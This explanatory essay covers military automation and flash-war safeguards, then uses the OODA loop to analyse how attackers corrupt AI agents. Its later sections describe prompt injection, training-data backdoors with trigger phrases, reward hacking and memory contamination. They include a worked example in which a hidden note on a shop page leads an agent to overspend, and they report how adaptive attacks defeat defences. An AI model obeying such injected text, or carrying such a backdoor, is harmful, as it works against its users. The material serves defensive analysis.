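Automation might even prevent some wars. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on the subject focuses on risks and neglects advantages in bargaining. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, imagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with American ships that would automatically fire on any Soviet vessel crossing the blockade. If Soviet leaders believed this, they would know that crossing meant war and might be less likely to try. But Horowitz doubted that the United States could prove the ships were automatic,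 and the Soviets might have assumed it was bluffing.

There is no well-documented case of a war that began as a flash war. This is only slightly reassuring, because heavily automated forces have rarely faced each other in peacetime. Both sides in Ukraine use drones with AI, but they were already at war.

### Safeguards and agreements

White wants commanders to raise the confidence threshold to near-certainty in a tense standoff and lower it when defending against a fast attack. This would stop some errors, but White's own scenario begins with a wrong prediction made with high confidence.

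Confidence scores can also mislead without any deception. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000. In an exercise where half the events are attacks, 99.9% of its alarms are correct, but in a standoff where one event in 10,000 is an attack, only about 9% are. A commander who relied on the exercise figure during the standoff would be almost certain that each alarm was real, when most were false.

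White also proposes that systems default to restraint when uncertain, for example by going into standby. According to CNAS, US Army crews in Iraq in 2003 kept their Patriot air-defence batteries in standby after one shot down a British aircraft. Just over a week later, a false missile track appeared and an operator brought one battery to "ready". It was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired at once and hit a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. A system that defaults to standby therefore needs a second safeguard, so that leaving standby is not enough to make it fire. Restraint also carries a risk, because a force that waits may lose its weapons if the attack is real.

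Automatic stops have a similar weakness. In a market, they halt trading for everyone, but an army can stop only its own weapons, and an enemy that learns what triggers the stop could set it off before attacking. Automatic stops are more useful against malfunctions. People halted the Patriot batteries after each mistake, and the batteries might otherwise have shot down more friendly aircraft.

Only an agreement can restrain both sides. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the most dangerous decision but not the drones and missiles that might start a conventional clash, and it gives neither country a way to check on the other. Checking is hard because a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ by only one software setting. A phone call doesn't solve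 the problem either. If Petrov's superiors had called Washington in 1983, the American government would have denied launching missiles whether or not it had.

Altmann and Sauer suggest fitting weapons with "glass boxes", secure recorders that log the data passing between a weapon and its operators. After a suspected violation, a country would have to give the encrypted records to an international monitoring organisation. The recorders could not stop a flash war in progress, but they would make secret automation riskier. That might give each side enough confidence to hold back in the second game above. In the first game, the countries would also have to agree on a penalty that outweighs the advantage of speed.

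## How does the loop describe AI agents, and how can attackers corrupt it?

Military writers apply the loop to whole armed forces, but it also describes a single AI agent, which repeatedly reads something, interprets it, picks a next step and takes it. An opponent can beat the agent without being faster by writing the web page it reads.

### The four stages in an agent

An agent observes when it takes in the user's request and whatever its tools return, such as web pages, emails and error messages. Its orientation comes from the model's weights, its context and its memory. The weights are the numbers set in training, and they hold the model's general knowledge and habits. The context is the text the agent is currently working on, and the memory holds notes from earlier sessions. The agent decides when it chooses the next step, and acts when it calls a tool, for example to run a search or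 make a payment. The result of that call is its next observation.

Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* proposes a similar scheme for machines in general. It replaces genetic heritage in Boyd's loop with the design of the chip, cultural traditions with the operating system, and previous experience with what the algorithms have learned. For a language model, the weights are a better match for all three, because the chip has little effect on how the model interprets a web page.

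Boyd's arrow from orientation back to observation also applies to AI agents. An agent that wrongly assumes its user wants to fly on Friday will search only for Friday flights, and nothing it finds will correct the mistake. Orienting and deciding are harder to separate, because the model may interpret a page and choose a response in the same stretch of text. The four stages are therefore better for sorting risks than for describing separate parts of the software.

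Engineers already had a similar cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, call it a widely recognised framework for systems that adapt by themselves. For example, a shop's software might monitor visits to its website, predict that the servers will be overloaded, plan to add two more and start them. That works well when the visitors are customers. Boyd's version adds an opponent, who might send fake visitors to run up the shop's bill, and the software would waste more money the faster it reacted to them.

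### The loop in cyber defence

Network defenders have used the loop since the early 2000s. Blaha cites a 2004 proposal that matched observe, orient and decide to detect, assess and respond. A defender tries to complete these steps before an intruder's next move. *Countermind* (2025) proposes a system that would run the loop automatically to protect a language model. It would record what users do, compare that with past events, choose a response such as lowering a user's trust score, and carry it out.

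A slower response is sometimes better. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes a defender who suspects that an intruder controls one computer. Isolating the computer at once reduces the danger but may alert the intruder. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment may show what the intruder wants.

Zager and Zager (2017) argued in *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* that a focus on speed misses Boyd's point entirely. In one of their examples, a criminal emails an employee false payment details. The criminal words the email to get past the spam filter, and the firewall finds no harmful files because the message contains only text. The employee believes the email and enters the new account number. The accounting system checks the employee's password, which is genuine, and pays the criminal. Each safeguard worked correctly on the information it had, so making the safeguards faster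 would only have sped up the payment.

Zager and Zager prefer to slow the attacker down. If a company adds a few random characters to its staff's email addresses, an attacker who guesses addresses will get more of them wrong, and the rejected messages will reveal the attack.

### Raghavan and Schneier's argument

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue that AI agents let the adversary into the loop by design. Their main example is prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2022. In this attack, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. A well-built database keeps commands separate from data, so it stores the surname "Delete" as a name and doesn't run it as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream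 reliably marks which words it should obey. More accurate models wouldn't solve this, because an agent that understands a page perfectly can still follow the attacker's instructions in it.

The essay lists risks at every stage:

- **Observe:** Besides prompt injection, an attacker can send false sensor signals or alter what a camera sees. A sticker may be enough to fool computer vision.
- **Orient:** An attacker can plant text on websites and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. The finished model may behave normally for months or years, until it meets a trigger phrase. One poisoned item can affect many products built on the same model.
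- **Decide:** Someone who gives the model further training can change how it chooses, for example so that it prefers malicious sources. Raghavan and Schneier also list reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the intended task, and objectives that differ from what its developers wanted. Neither of these requires an attacker.
- **Act:** An attacker can alter the agent's output or cause it to misuse a tool. Tools generally carry out a call without checking how the agent came to make it. Their descriptions are also text that the model reads, so these can contain injections too.

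Contamination can also outlast a single task. If an agent summarises a conversation that contains an injection, the summary may preserve the injection. Deleting the history would remove it, along with everything useful in that history. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a scheme that treats memory as a separate layer, alongside perception, reasoning and action. That seems sensible, since cleaning up a memory is a different job from checking a new web page.

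Raghavan and Schneier conclude that a loop's speed is irrelevant when an adversary controls its inputs, and that speed can be a weakness because it leaves less time for checking. They describe the problem as a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." An agent that is fast and smart can't verify its inputs, one that is smart and secure checks everything slowly, and one that is fast and secure must have limited abilities.

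Their answer is integrity, the assurance that nobody has wrongly altered data or processing. They write that computer security uses replication to keep systems running and encryption to keep secrets, but has not dealt with integrity in the same way. A digital signature can show that a page is exactly as the shop published it, but not that the page is honest or that the model has interpreted it correctly. Raghavan and Schneier want "semantic integrity", which would cover both, and say that designers must build it into the architecture, but they don't explain how.

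Schneier's website lists Raghavan and Schneier's essay in the September/October 2025 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, while the bibliographic site Researchr lists it in volume 23, number 6, for November/December. Researchr is probably right, because the journal appears every two months and the May/June issue was number 3, which would make number 6 the November/December issue. Schneier had already posted the text on his blog on October 20.

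### A shopping agent and a misleading page

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for less than $40. One shop has added a note to its page, hidden from human visitors, that the customer prefers the shop's own brand. Anthropic warns that every page, advertisement or embedded document a browsing agent loads could contain such text.

The agent observes the prices, the reviews and the note. When it orients, the note is in the context beside the user's request, and the model wrongly treats it as part of that request. Two kettles meet the request, one at $25 with excellent reviews and the shop's own kettle at $39 with slightly worse reviews. The agent decides on the shop's own kettle. Then it acts by calling the payment tool, which confirms that the card is valid and the price is under the limit, and pays.

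The user has lost $14 and has a slightly worse kettle. The agent may also save a note that the user prefers this brand. A month later, it buys a toaster of the same brand from a legitimate website, and anyone who inspects that website will find nothing wrong.

The shop could also have misled the agent by inventing good reviews, which fool people too. A defence that separates instructions from data would stop the hidden note but not the reviews, because they contain no instructions.

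### Did Boyd assume trusted inputs?

Raghavan and Schneier write that traditional OODA analysis assumes trusted inputs, and that getting inside an adversary's loop meant operating faster than he did. That is true of the popular circular version of the loop, but Boyd himself made deception central. Eight years before Raghavan and Schneier's essay, Zager and Zager described every cyberattack as an abuse of somebody's loop. They illustrate Boyd's idea with Operation Bolo in the Vietnam War, in which American fighters flew bombers' routes, used their call signs and carried electronics that imitated them. North Vietnamese controllers sent fighters to attack the supposed bombers, and those fighters suffered heavy losses.

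The essay's claim is fairer as a description of computing. Zager and Zager themselves complained that software versions of the loop failed to allow for manipulated data. Prompt injection also goes further than most military deception, because an agent that follows an injected instruction may start working for the attacker. The North Vietnamese controllers misidentified the aircraft, but they were still trying to defend their country. People can be tricked into serving an attacker too, as the employee who paid the criminal was, but an employee can learn to phone the supplier before changing an account number.

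### Is the trilemma true?

Raghavan and Schneier give one sentence of reasoning for each pair in the trilemma, not a proof. The weakest step is the claim that a smart and secure agent must be slow "because AI itself can't be used for" the checking.

Some checks don't need AI. A line of ordinary code can refuse any purchase above $40 almost instantly, and no text on a web page can override it, but it would have allowed the $39 kettle. Judging whether a purchase is what the user really wanted takes some intelligence, and the trilemma applies more strongly to that kind of check.

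Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, suggest a way round it. They accept that some security decisions need a model, but would strictly limit what that model sees and what it may decide. In the kettle example, a second model could receive the user's request and a table of prices and ratings, but none of the text from the shop's page, which contains the hidden note. It would decide only whether the choice fits the request, and would probably object to the more expensive kettle with the worse reviews. This is a design argument rather than a test result, but it shows that an AI can make a quick check without seeing the attacker's words.

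*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* also says that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader replied on Schneier's blog that shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and still work fairly well. The essay's own example of replication supports this objection, since replication keeps a service running when individual computers fail.

Whether this works against an attacker depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. If the same trick fools all of them, 100 in 1,000 will get through, no better than with a single checker. An attacker will look for such a trick, and one that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies too. Raghavan and Schneier are right that adding more models may not help much. But a spending limit,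 a checker that never sees the page and a user who confirms the order are likely to fail in different ways.

### Can anyone stop prompt injection?

The essay says that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" (large language models). *AgentSys* (2026) sorts defenses into three layers: training the model to ignore instructions in data, filtering the data before the model reads it, and using controls outside the model to restrict what the agent can do.

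Evidence from 2025 on training and filtering was discouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted material. Fixed attacks got through it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks got through more than 95% of the time.

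Models have become much harder to fool since then. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 123 test cases before it added protections (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that in 2026 no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure for OpenAI's model that implies about 29 successes per 1,000 attacks hidden in outside material.

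These tests differ, so the figures show only a rough trend. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers choose their methods and can try again. VentureBeat reported results from February 2026 for an Anthropic model that operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

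A safety check that stops every attack in a test may still fail against a determined attacker. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular system, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells security services, but its result is consistent with Rehberger's.

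An agent may also be only as secure as its weakest model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passes some risky requests to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was against that fallback model.

### Separating instructions from data

The most promising defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. For the kettle, the program might collect the prices and ratings, discard anything over $40, and buy the kettle with the best rating. The second model fills in the prices and ratings. The hidden note can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never read the note.

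In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents that delegate work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The remaining weakness was that one agent would correctly treat text as untrusted data, then include it in a message to another agent, which would take the whole message as an instruction. Adding a separate channel for untrusted data between agents reduced the success rate to 0.0%.

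This contradicts the essay's claim that every proposed solution introduces new ways to inject instructions, or at least shows that designers can block some of them. The low rates are also stronger evidence than a model's score on a list of attacks, because the design itself limits what outside text can do. The protection makes agents somewhat less useful, though Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

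Xiang and colleagues think that benchmarks understate this drawback. AgentDojo is the most popular test and the basis of the one that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, but only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions along the way. Real tasks often do. If the kettle with the best rating is out of stock, a fixed program may fail, while an agent that rewrites its program after reading the page gives the page some influence again. In Boyd's terms, CaMeL protects orientation by blocking much of the feedback that is supposed to correct it.

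Separation also leaves other parts of the loop exposed. It can't detect that the shop's reviews are fake, and it wouldn't help if someone had poisoned the training data of the model that writes the program, because that model could then write a bad program from an honest request.

The essay therefore seems right that a language model can't yet guarantee its own safety against injection, but too pessimistic about the systems that engineers can build around one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, and limits on the tools, data and passwords that an agent could reach if every layer failed. A shopping agent's limit, for example, could be a prepaid card with $40 on it.
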